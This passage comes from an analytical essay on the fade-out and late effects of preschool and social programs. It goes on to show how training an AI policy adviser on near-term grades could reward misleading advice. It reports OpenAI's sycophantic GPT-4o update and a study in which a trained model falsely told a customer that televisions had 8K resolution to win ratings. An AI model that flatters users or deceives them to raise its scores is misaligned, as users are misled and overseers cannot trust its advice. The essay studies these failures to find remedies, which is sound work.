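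Protzko's meta-analysis found that the scores of children in IQ-raising programs fell afterward, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the children forgot what they had learned. An IQ score compares a child with others of the same age, so a seven-year-old who answers more questions than she did at six will still lose IQ points if other children her age have improved faster.

Hojman, in the *Web Appendix to “New Evidence for an Old Puzzle”*, tried to separate the two explanations for preschool. He found that IQ gains had shrunk by age ten in all seven of the randomized early programs he compared, and in most of them almost nothing remained. In his account of catching up, the first experience of formal education gives a child the biggest boost. An invented example shows how this closes a gap:

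1. A first year of any formal schooling adds 8 IQ points, and a later start to another kind of schooling adds 2.
2. After preschool, the program children lead by 8 points.
3. Both groups then start school. The program children gain 2 points and the control children gain 8.
4. The program children are now 10 points above where they started and the control children 8, so the lead is 2 points, although nobody has lost anything.

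In his alternative account, the skills that preschool teaches wear off faster than other skills. Data from Perry can't distinguish the two accounts, because every child who attended preschool then went to school, and both accounts imply the same shrinking gap. Hojman therefore used the Infant Health and Development Program, in which children's attendance varied more from one period to the next. When he allowed for both accounts at once, he found no support for skills wearing off as a major cause. Wear-off could explain fade-out by itself only if it were implausibly fast. The test is careful, but it rests on a single program.

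The Building Blocks trials support the same conclusion. Watts, Botvin and colleagues measured how much the control children learned in kindergarten, after the program was over. Among places with the same effect after preschool, each extra SD of learning in the control group went with a program effect 0.53 SD smaller at the end of kindergarten (standard error 0.20). No other feature they tested predicted the later effect as well. But part of this relationship is automatic, because the control children's kindergarten score is used to calculate both their learning and the program's effect. If they happened to do well on test day, their learning would look larger and the effect smaller, even if catching up played no part.

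Dietrichson and colleagues propose two reasons why children might learn more slowly after a program. They may be unable to build on what they learned, for example because their next teacher starts again from the beginning. Or parents and schools may give them less help once they seem to be doing well, as when a school moves its reading specialist to children who now seem to need more help. Researchers can't yet tell these explanations apart from the data, and the difference matters for judging a program. If the specialist's time goes to other children, those children benefit, and comparing only the two original groups will miss that gain or even count it against the program.

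### Tests and scales

Some fade-out could come from how outcomes are measured. Tests that a program's own researchers design tend to show larger effects, which may inflate both the first result and the later fade-out. Dietrichson and colleagues used only standardized tests and still found fade-out, so this can't be the main explanation for their findings, but it may account for part of the average across the 87 trials.

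An effect measured in standard deviations (SD) can also shrink if children's scores spread out with age. Suppose a program gives pupils a permanent lead of 6 points. If scores have an SD of 20 points in first grade and 30 in fourth grade, the effect falls from 0.30 to 0.20 SD although the lead is the same.

But changing scales probably explain little, because effects fade outside academic tests too. In a 2024 analysis cited by Hart and colleagues, effects on social and emotional skills faded by about half in the year after a program, as did effects on academic skills. Dietrichson and colleagues conclude that measurement and estimation problems explain only a small part of fade-out. In their 2020 review, Bailey and colleagues also judged fade-out to be a real change, not merely an artifact of measurement.

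### The schools that come afterward

Many advocates of preschool argue that early gains fade because the elementary schools that follow are low-quality. If that is right, better schools should preserve the gains. The best evidence for this is Johnson and Jackson's finding that Head Start raised adult earnings more where later school spending was higher. Rosengarten and colleagues also cite a Boston study in which preschool gains lasted longer in kindergartens that spent more time on open-ended skills. That study was correlational, so those kindergartens may have differed in other ways.

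The opposite prediction is just as logical, because a good school quickly teaches the control children what they missed, which closes the gap. Watts, Botvin and colleagues found that the effects of Building Blocks faded faster in places where the control children learned more. However, they measured children's learning, not the quality of teaching, and followed the children for only one year.

Both can be true, because a better school changes the gap only if one group gains more from it than the other. The gap can last if teachers give program children harder work while others learn the basics. But if everyone gets the same lesson, the children who know least will probably gain most, which would narrow the gap. Higher school spending may lead to more of the first kind of teaching in some places and more of the second in others, so knowing that schools are better isn't enough to predict whether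 the gap will last.

### Lasting gains in skills that nobody measured

Benefits in adulthood are harder to explain than fade-out. If the skill a program taught has faded, something else must have caused the benefit. Many researchers think it was self-control, persistence or good conduct, and the behavior ratings in Project STAR support this view.

The broader evidence gives less support to the idea that social and emotional skills are responsible for the benefit. If they were, program effects on these skills should last longer, but the 2024 analysis found that they faded at the same rate. Programs with larger effects on these skills should also have larger adult effects, but among Hart and colleagues' 29 programs the multiplier for social and emotional skills was slightly negative, at −0.06, compared with 0.16 for academic skills. The two figures are too imprecise to show a real difference,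 but they don't suggest that social skills matter more.

Researchers can always attribute a late effect to an unmeasured skill, since nobody can show that the skill didn't change. In Hart and colleagues' equation, about three-quarters of the average adult effect (0.03 of 0.04 SD) is unrelated to the measured early gains. Unmeasured skills would produce that result, but so would several other causes. To test the explanation, researchers would have to name the skill before the adult results arrive and measure it in every follow-up.

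### Doors opened at key moments

A short-lived gain can have lasting benefits if it comes at the right time. Suppose a middle school raises a girl's grades just before she applies to high school, and she gets into a better one that prepares her for college. She would still have benefited even if her lead on tests vanished within a year of admission. Hart and colleagues illustrate this with charter middle schools. In 1988 Martin Woodhead compared the process to a relay race, with the early skill as a runner who drops out after handing over the baton.

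Perry offers some support for this explanation, because its program kept many girls out of special classes when the IQ gain was still fresh or had only just faded. Boston fits less well, because its preschools changed neither special education placement nor the quality of children's later schools. If Boston's preschools did lead to a new opportunity, it was one the researchers did not look at, or it came as late as high school, when behavior improved.

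None of the meta-analyses tests this explanation directly, but researchers could check it. If it is right, the adult benefits should be largest for people who were close to a cut-off, such as pupils whose scores were just below the line for special education or for a selective school, and near zero for those whose placement was never in doubt.

### Small effects that spread

Hart, Bailey, Watts and their colleagues favor what they call the Large Interconnected Network Theory, in which fade-out is normal. According to this theory, a child's skills, relationships and surroundings all influence one another, so a program that changes one of them also changes the others slightly. The program's large effect on its target fades, but a small effect on everything else remains.

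Suppose a program raises one of ten skills by 0.30 SD and has no effect on the other nine. Suppose also that each year, every skill keeps half of its own advantage and gains 5 percent of the advantage in each of the others.

| Years after the program | The skill the program taught | Each of the other nine skills | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 SD | 0 | 0.030 SD |
| 1 | 0.150 SD | 0.015 SD | 0.029 SD |
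| 2 | 0.082 SD | 0.021 SD | 0.027 SD |
| 5 | 0.028 SD | 0.023 SD | 0.023 SD |
| 10 | 0.018 SD | 0.018 SD | 0.018 SD |

A researcher who tests only the taught skill finds that the effect shrinks by more than 90 percent in five years, while the average effect across all ten skills shrinks by less than a quarter. Adult outcomes such as employment depend on many skills, so the average may be a better guide to them. In this example the average effect eventually reaches zero, but very slowly.

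The theory fits the main result of the 29 programs, in which adult effects were about as large as the effects left after fade-out. Hart and colleagues' simulations based on the theory also resembled their data. This support is limited because the same group proposed the theory, the study was not designed to test it, and any small, stable remaining effect would fit it.

Other evidence goes against the simplest form of this theory. If effects survive by spreading, programs that improve several skills at once should have longer-lasting effects. In the 87 trials, programs aimed at both academic and social skills kept less of their effect. In the Building Blocks trials, math gains did not last longer at sites where the program had also improved other skills, and the estimate was slightly negative (−0.20, standard error 0.16). Neither result is precise enough to rule the theory out.

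### Are sleeper effects artifacts?

Skeptics argue that most reported sleeper effects come from how researchers collect and present results. One problem is that when a small trial finds a statistically significant result for a small effect, it overestimates that effect, and people remember the significant results. Hart and colleagues' average trial had 916 children at the end of the program, and if a fifth later dropped out, 733 would remain. The standard error of an effect in such a trial is about 2 ÷ √733, or 0.074 SD, so an estimate has to reach about 0.14 SD to be significant. If the true adult effect is 0.04 SD, a significant estimate will be at least three and a half times the true effect.

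Researchers also measure more outcomes later, which gives them more chances of finding an effect. Across the 29 programs, they reported about six outcomes per program when it ended and 16 in adulthood. If a program did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 26 percent among six outcomes and 56 percent among 16. Real outcomes are correlated, so both figures are too high, but a false positive is still more likely among the adult outcomes.

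Reporting outcomes in different units can make a steady effect look like a recovery. In a hypothetical example from Hart and colleagues, a program's effect on tests falls from 0.20 to 0.02 SD, and the program later raises college enrollment by 3 percentage points. But 3 points is about 0.05 SD, and the uncertainty around a test effect of 0.02 SD usually includes 0.05. The later test effect and the enrollment effect could therefore be the same size.

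By the same conversion, Boston's rise of 8.3 points in on-time college enrollment is about 0.14 SD, with a standard error of about 0.05. The effects on state tests were 0.01 and 0.03 SD, with standard errors of 0.06. If the estimates are independent, the college and test effects differ by only about one and a half standard errors. A steady effect of around 0.10 SD on both test scores and enrollment would be consistent with these results. So Boston's lottery is good evidence of a late benefit, but weaker evidence that the effect on test scores was smaller.

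Selective follow-up is another reason for doubt. In the 29 programs, outcomes that researchers remeasured had an average first effect of 0.20 SD, compared with 0.15 for all outcomes, which suggests that researchers tended to follow up on outcomes that had shown larger effects at first. Less precise studies also reported larger adult effects (p = 0.02). A standard correction for this pattern cuts the averages by 40 to 90 percent.

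Hart and colleagues have several replies. They averaged all the adult outcomes they could recover, not just the highlighted ones, and the average was still above zero. The p-values did not bunch just below 0.05, as they would if researchers had kept adjusting their analyses until the results were significant. Programs with adult follow-ups started with effects of 0.15 SD, no larger than the 0.20 SD for other programs in the group's earlier collection. By contrast, in MDRC's college trials, the programs with long follow-ups had clearly done better at first. Small studies may also have larger effects because their programs were more intensive, in which case the correction removes part of a real effect.

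The statistical checks do not settle the size of the adult effect. One model of selective reporting that sorts results into a few broad bands of significance implies that the published adult effects are about 40 to 50 percent too small, but the same model with more bands implies that they are about 50 percent too large. There is good evidence that programs have some adult benefit on average, but poor evidence on whether it is 0.02 or 0.10 SD. The evidence is against the view that a typical program produces a dramatic recovery.

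Averages across many programs can't rule out late effects in particular ones. Hart and colleagues combined subgroups into a single effect for everyone, which guards against subgroup results that arise by chance but would have hidden the gain for younger children in Moving to Opportunity. They also required an effect measured at the end of the program, which excludes Boston's lottery because nobody tested the children then. Their collection is therefore better at showing what is typical than at finding rare programs whose benefits appear late.

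### Which explanation fits which case

| Explanation | Cases it fits | Cases it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Control children catch up | Building Blocks, Perry's IQ lead, Head Start's three-year-olds | Tennessee's pre-K deficit |
| Children forget | No clear case | The trials for at-risk pupils, whose skills kept growing |
| The test or its scale changes | The kindergarten number-sense program, a small part of the fade-out in Project STAR | The rest of the sharp drop in Project STAR |
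| Later schools sustain gains | Head Start's early decades | Head Start's younger siblings, whose schools had more money |
| Unmeasured skills last | Project STAR, perhaps Boston | Programs whose effects on social skills faded as well |
| Doors open at key moments | Perry's girls, perhaps the boys in Moving to Opportunity | Boston, before high school |
| Small effects spread | The average of the 29 programs | Moving to Opportunity, where the gain is large and absent in the teens |
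| Chance and selection | Perry's effect on male crime, at least in part | Boston's college enrollment |

Most of these matches are judgments, because few of the trials measured what would confirm them. More than one explanation can apply to a program. In Perry, the control children probably caught up on IQ, better classroom placement may have helped the girls, and chance may have exaggerated the effect on men's arrests.

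Some late effects may need none of these explanations. In Moving to Opportunity, earnings in the mid-twenties may have been the first outcome that could reflect the younger children's years in a better neighborhood. Job training delays earnings while people are in class.

Tennessee's results are the hardest to explain because the pre-K children ended up behind their control group. Catching up by the control group can erase a lead but not reverse it, and the same is true of forgetting if children forget only what preschool taught them. Of the causes that Dietrichson and colleagues consider plausible, only a loss of attention from parents or schools could easily put children behind. For example, a teacher who assumes that the pre-K children are fine might give the others more help for years. Steven Barnett has made a similar suggestion, still untested, about how Tennessee's elementary schools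 treated those children.

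## What near-term grading would teach an AI adviser on social policy

Suppose a Tennessee official had asked an AI adviser in 2010 whether to expand pre-K, and a grader had scored the answer by how the children were doing at the end of the year. Advice to expand would have scored high, and training would have made the adviser more likely to recommend pre-K elsewhere. The first sixth-grade tests supported the opposite advice seven years later, long after the adviser's training would have ended. How much this matters depends on how often early results mislead, and on whether training pushes an adviser toward the cases where they do.

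### How scores change a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Other developers use similar methods. The steps are roughly these:

1. Developers start with a base model that has learned to predict text.
2. They train it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models.
3. They give it a question and have it write several answers.
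4. Graders score the answers. A grader may be a user who clicks thumbs-up, an expert who checks the answer against a guideline, or another model that has learned to predict such people's ratings.
5. A training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
6. After many rounds of steps 3 to 5, the developers test the model and release it.

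In a simple version of step 5, the adjustment is

change in the model = step size × (score − average score) × direction that makes this answer more likely

The training formula doesn't include what happens after someone follows the advice, so a child's earnings at 25 can't alter an adjustment made to the model when she was four. Late results can reach a model only if graders guess them correctly, if researchers published them for earlier programs, or if someone records both the advice and its outcome and trains a later model on them. The last route is slow, since a preschool's adult results take about two decades to appear, while OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

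So a lot depends on the grader's guess, and the adviser can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the value of advice to a user as

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺrᴺ

Here r₀, r₁ and so on measure how well things go for the user at each later step, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives distant steps less weight. Right after the conversation, the user knows none of the r values, so her rating reflects her expectations, which the conversation has just shaped. An adviser can therefore get a higher rating by giving better advice or by making her more optimistic, and the formula in step 5 doesn't distinguish between the two.

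### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI saw something like this in its own product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and so probably added to the sycophancy.

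Before release, the model did well on standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It went with the users' response over the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call." By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

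This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't include an estimate of how much of the change came from the clicks. It is still good evidence that immediate scores can push a model in a direction its developers did not want, and that good scores can outweigh an expert's unease. But the episode differs from the program cases because the fault was visible in the conversations themselves, so the company noticed it within days. Bad advice on preschool could be harder to notice, since it can be polite, balanced and well written.

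In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery, which people may tire of, but it would not have helped in Cambridge-Somerville, where many participants still praised the program three decades later.

### How governments judge their AI tools

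Officials who use an AI tool for policy work grade it too, when they decide whether to keep it or change it. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, UK officials increasingly use language models to gather evidence and suggest a policy that would achieve a given goal. At a civil service event in 2024, for example, presenters used a government tool called Redbox to analyze a document on the problems of the National Grid and summarize a regulator's ideas for improving it.

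The government's central AI team retired its Redbox code in December 2025, but the Department for Business and Trade had developed its own version, now called DBT Assist. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, say that two years of iterating with users shaped it. Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, says one use of DBT Assist is checking the quality of submissions to ministers. If a team keeps the features officials like and drops the rest, officials' preferences shape the tool much as they would if a model were trained on their ratings, only more slowly.

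The published evaluations measure results that are available quickly:

- The Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant, for three months from October 2024. Woolgar (2025) lists what the trial set out to measure: use, time savings, satisfaction and accuracy. The Department for Business and Trade (2025) asked staff to keep diaries and planned interviews, a cost-benefit analysis and sessions in which observers watched people do the same task with and without the tool. It found that Copilot saved most users time, but it found no evidence of higher productivity, as Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports.
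- The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) judged the same product by task efficiency, job satisfaction and work quality. In a six-month trial with 3,549 staff, the average saving was 19 minutes a day, and 73 percent reported better-quality work, according to Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*.
- Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* reproduces a government answer about tools built by the central AI team. Officials using Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations, needed a median of 23 seconds to review each one. Minute, which writes up meetings, saved an hour of work for each hour-long meeting.

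None of these measures depends on how a policy turned out. They are reasonable for judging office software, which is most of what the departments were testing. They would be a poor way to judge a tool that recommends policies, because a quick, convincing submission for the wrong program would score well on all of them.

Accuracy is the measure closest to the quality of advice, and departments find it hard to assess. Jeni Tennison, who chairs a panel that advises the UK government on responsible use of AI, writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that the outputs of language models are hard to evaluate, especially when public bodies have no set of questions with good answers. No such set could exist yet for a question such as whether a new kind of preschool will help.

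The Department for Transport's consultation tool asks several language models to match each response to a theme, and accepts the match only if most of them agree. People check the list of themes. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports that the tool was still systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. A majority vote cancels mistakes that models make independently but keeps any mistake that most of them share. If every model on a grading panel has learned from the same literature that preschool gains last, a vote will not correct them.

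### What early indicators would have rewarded

The table applies the same idea to the programs in the earlier sections, for a hypothetical grader who scores advice only by the indicator in the second column.

| Program | Near-term indicator | Advice that would have scored well | Later result | Was the indicator right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry Preschool | IQ lead of 0.75 SD at age five | Fund it | More high school graduates, higher earnings | **Yes** |
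| Perry Preschool | IQ lead of 0.08 SD at age eight | Drop it | The same | No |
| Three preschool curricula in Ypsilanti | Similar school results up to age 10 | Use any of them | More delinquency at 15 after direct instruction, in a very small study | No, if the finding holds |
| Head Start, national trial | Modest test gains after one year | Keep funding it | Test gains mostly gone by first grade, adult results not yet studied | Unknown |
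| Tennessee pre-K | Clear lead at the end of the year | Expand it | Lower test scores and more rule-breaking by sixth grade | No, so far |
| Boston preschools | No gain on state tests | Drop it | More students went straight to college | No |
| Project STAR, better classrooms | Higher scores at the end of kindergarten | Copy the better classrooms | Higher earnings in the mid-twenties | **Yes** |
| Project STAR, better classrooms | Almost no difference in fourth grade | Ignore the differences | The same | No |
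| Moving to Opportunity, children under 13 | No gain in test scores or teenage earnings | Stop the vouchers | Higher earnings from the mid-twenties | No |
| Moving to Opportunity, teenagers | The same | Stop the vouchers | Less college attendance, no gain in earnings | **Yes** |
| Riverside's jobs-first program | Employment up by about 12 points in the first 18 months | Push people into jobs quickly | A real gain that faded, while training caught up or pulled ahead | **Yes** on whether it helped, no on whether it was best |
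| Cambridge-Somerville | No clear difference in court records after three years | Drop it | No benefit, possibly harm | **Yes** |
| Cambridge-Somerville | Praise from participants, though collected decades later | Repeat it | The same | No |

The early indicator was right in four rows, wrong in seven, half right in one and untested in one. These counts don't estimate how often near-term grading fails, because the programs aren't typical and choosing different indicators would change them.

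In four of the seven rows where the indicator was wrong, it would have led an adviser to reject something that helped. In two, it would have led the adviser to approve something that did not help, and in the curriculum study it would have missed a harm. An adviser trained on such scores would therefore favor programs with quick, visible effects and turn down those whose benefits take time, including some of the best ones.

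Grading a few years later would not reliably fix this, as the rows for Perry and STAR show.

### Getting what you measure

Training an AI adviser on near-term grades is something like searching thousands of answers for the one with the best early score, which nobody did with the designs of these programs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that this kind of search makes near-term measurement dangerous. In his example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants can't learn by trial and error, because no result comes back in time, and so has to understand why a given choice would lead to good results.

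Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies for any goal that is easy to measure. He predicts that people will respond by choosing proxies for what they care about, such as reported crime for actual crime, and that the proxies will diverge from the real goals over time. One of his examples is legislation that seems to address real problems but makes them harder to see. He thinks people will notice and fix the proxies for a while, but that the fixes will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning and will themselves depend on measurable goals.

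His essay is an argument without data. It describes what he thinks would happen if researchers failed to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, though in the discussion below it he writes that his median expectation is that they will succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. For a policy adviser, the relevant claim is the more modest one that heavily optimizing a proxy can make it a worse guide than before.

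Whether that happens depends on why the proxy is wrong. Suppose an adviser picks programs by their effect on tests at the end of the year, and the score has two parts. One is a lasting gain, which varies between programs with an SD of 0.10. The other part varies with an SD of 0.20 and is either luck or drill, by which I mean practice on the test itself that displaces other learning. Every 0.10 SD of drill costs 0.05 SD later. If both parts average zero and follow independent bell curves, the lasting gain makes up, on average,

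0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.20²) = 20 percent

of any early score. The numbers are invented.

| Early score of the chosen program | Expected later effect if the rest is luck | Expected later effect if the rest is drill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | +0.06 SD | −0.06 SD |
| 0.60 SD | +0.12 SD | −0.12 SD |

Early scores look the same whether the part that doesn't reflect lasting benefit is luck or drill. If it is luck, the adviser expects too much and wastes money, but choosing a higher score still leads to a better program on average. If it is drill, choosing a higher score leads to a worse program, which does damage, and the harder the adviser searches, the worse the result. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines overoptimization as using a metric to the point where further optimization is "ineffective or harmful," which covers both cases.

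Most of the errors in the table seem to come from chance or from tests that missed a program's effects, rather than from teaching that favored early scores. In Boston, for example, state tests missed whatever preschool changed. Tennessee may be an exception if its pre-K classes taught skills that showed up early at the expense of others, but the researchers there call that idea speculative. The chatbot that gave students answers in a Turkish school is a clearer example of favoring early scores.

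The best evidence that training itself enlarges the error comes from Liang and colleagues. They trained small language models to advise simulated customers who could not see the products' features, and a larger model played the customers and gave the ratings. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the customers' purchases fell below zero. In one example, the trained model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the sets on offer had that resolution, when neither did.

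Reviewers are supposed to catch this, but they can't point to harm that has not happened. Someone who inspected Tennessee's program at the end of the pre-K year would have found little to object to. But reviewers can object to the way a plan is supposed to work. OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that something was off, with no number to support it, and they were right. It is hard to get a decision-maker to give that kind of objection any weight against a favorable score.

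### Replies from evidence and from practice

Much of this worry applies only if advice is graded by the early results of the program it recommends. In practice, graders mostly compare an answer with expert judgment and published research, including studies that took decades. A grader can therefore give a high score today to an answer that cites Boston's long-term college results.

This reply answers much of the problem, and the alternative can be very bad. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026), who has worked in the UK government, recalls policies that a few men wrote overnight in Downing Street. She also describes how the Ministry of Justice told prison staff in 2022 to stop calling prisoners "residents," when there were 60 years of research on how labels affect people. Gilbert found no clean causal study showing that calling prisoners "residents" reduces reoffending, but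 she found good evidence that negative labels change how others treat a person. An adviser graded against that literature would at least have mentioned it.

Expert graders can misjudge advice by relying on the available studies. In 2011, a grader who relied on HUD's final evaluation of Moving to Opportunity would have marked down an adviser for correctly predicting higher earnings for those who moved young. Long-run studies also describe programs as they were, and programs can change. A grader who relied on studies of Head Start's early years would have rewarded confident advice that the program worked in the 1990s, when the sibling comparison found no benefit. For a new program, experts have only early results and comparisons with older programs.

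Early effects also predict later ones on average. An adviser who applies the forecasting rule that Watts and colleagues fitted will do better than one who ignores early results, although early gains are much more weakly linked to adult outcomes.

A more serious limit is that researchers estimated both relationships from programs designed for many reasons. If an adviser learned to recommend whatever raises end-of-year scores, the programs it chose would contain more drill than those in the data, and the relationships would weaken or even change sign. An average from past programs can correct for luck, which measurement doesn't affect, but not for drill that the measurement itself encourages.

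Human officials are no better placed to learn from long-term results. Gilbert writes that officials who want to avoid blame sometimes choose policies with horizons so long that nobody can tell whether they worked until everyone responsible has moved on. Her main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of probation (the supervision of offenders in the community) in England and Wales. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed lower-risk cases to 21 private companies and paid them partly by results, without running a pilot. Data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company.

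The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offenses per reoffender rose by 22 percent. If the share had fallen from 50 to 48 percent, for example, total new offenses would still have risen by about 17 percent (0.96 × 1.22). Someone who looked only at the share would have called the reform a success. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

So an AI adviser should be compared with officials as they are. It has some advantages over them, such as being able to read every long-run study before answering. But people did raise concerns about the probation reform before the final results were in. Probation staff objected, and in 2016 a parliamentary committee warned that the payment model could not work, both on the basis of how probation operates. Training on quick scores would tend to discourage an adviser from giving such warnings if its graders found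 them unhelpful.

Different officials make different mistakes, but every office that uses the same model may get the same bad advice. A model is also trained on thousands of scores, each of which adjusts its later answers, while an official gets only a few appraisals a year. The comparison with human officials is fair when errors are random, but it is less reassuring when errors grow with optimization, because the model is optimized much more heavily.

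A last possibility is that a model graded on short tasks learns something general, such as honesty, and applies it to questions whose answers are known only much later. Liang and colleagues offer weak evidence that training carries over, for better or worse. They fine-tuned models only on shopping advice and tested them on unrelated questions. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the original model scored 0.44. It scored 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on ratings that took outcomes into account. These changes are small, and the tests can be marked at once, so the results don't show that training a model to be honest about shopping would give it good judgment about preschool programs.

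### Grading after a simulated outcome

The second kind of training in that comparison is the remedy that Liang and colleagues propose. The method has four steps:

1. The adviser talks to a real or simulated user.
2. The user makes a decision, such as which product to buy.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for example whether the product meets the user's needs.
4. The user, or a model standing in for the user, rates the adviser after seeing that outcome.

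The simulation does not use the adviser's conversation, so even if the simulation is inaccurate, the adviser can't earn a better rating by making the user hopeful. The researchers tested the method on 200 people, who each shopped with the help of one of two models and then learned whether their purchase met their requirements.

| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained after simulated outcomes |
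|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A value of −1 means the person bought something unsuitable, 0 means they bought nothing, and 1 means they bought the cheapest suitable product. The two models were nearly equal in satisfaction right after the advice, but a difference appeared as soon as people learned what they had bought.

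This is a strong result for shopping, and the researchers got similar ones in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice. In all three, a model can work out the outcome from a list of features, without anyone having to wait for it. The study did not test whether the simulator could predict an outcome that takes years to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need to change for processes with many stages.

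For social policy, the simulator would be the weak point. One trained on the research available in 2010 would probably have predicted that Tennessee's children would do well, and one that relied on test scores would have shown no benefit from Boston's preschools. Because the adviser could not improve the simulator's forecast through persuasion, training would no longer amplify the user's false hope, but it could still amplify the simulator's errors by leading the adviser toward programs that the simulator overrates.

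### Proxies, records and forecasts

Other remedies make more use of actual long-run outcomes. The surrogate index has the best record among them, based on its tests on California's job programs and on the nine trials in poorer countries.

But those tests used programs that nobody had tuned to raise the index. Training an adviser on an index could make the index unreliable. Developers can guard against this by keeping some measures out of training and using them only to decide whether to release or withdraw the adviser. If the training score keeps rising while the held-back measures stall, the adviser is probably learning to raise the index rather than to help. This safeguard works only if developers don't keep adjusting the training until the held-back measures look good too, because those measures would then be part of the training.

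Linked records, such as the tax and college data used for STAR, Boston and Moving to Opportunity, offer a slower check. To judge an adviser, someone would have to record which agencies received its advice and which followed it, then compare their residents with similar people elsewhere. This is much harder than following the winners and losers of a lottery, because agencies that follow advice may differ from those that don't, and there may be too few of them to detect an effect, just as no one could trace reoffending to a single probation company. Ideally, an agency would ask for advice on a program it already planned to allocate by lottery. Researchers could then use the records to test the adviser's prediction, though too late to correct that version of the adviser.

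Developers can avoid the wait for adult results by training and testing an adviser on trials that have already finished. They describe a program as it stood at its start, ask the model to forecast the adult results, and immediately score the forecast against what happened. The reward then depends on the late outcome, so the adviser has no reason to prefer programs with impressive early scores. Of these remedies, this one most directly changes what near-term grading teaches.

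It faces two obstacles. A model that has read about Perry can recite the result instead of forecasting it, and removing every trace of a famous study from the training text is hard. And there are few trials to use. With the 29 programs that Hart and colleagues collected, the standard error of a correlation between forecasts and results is roughly

1 ÷ √(29 − 3) ≈ 0.20

so a model whose forecasts correlated 0.3 with the truth would be hard to tell from one that was guessing. Forecasts of short-run results are much easier to test, but a model could predict next year's test scores very well and still be wrong about Boston.

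The cleanest tests use results that researchers have not yet published, such as high school graduation in Tennessee's trial and adult outcomes in Head Start's national trial. Developers could record an adviser's forecasts and reasons now and score the forecasts when the results come out.
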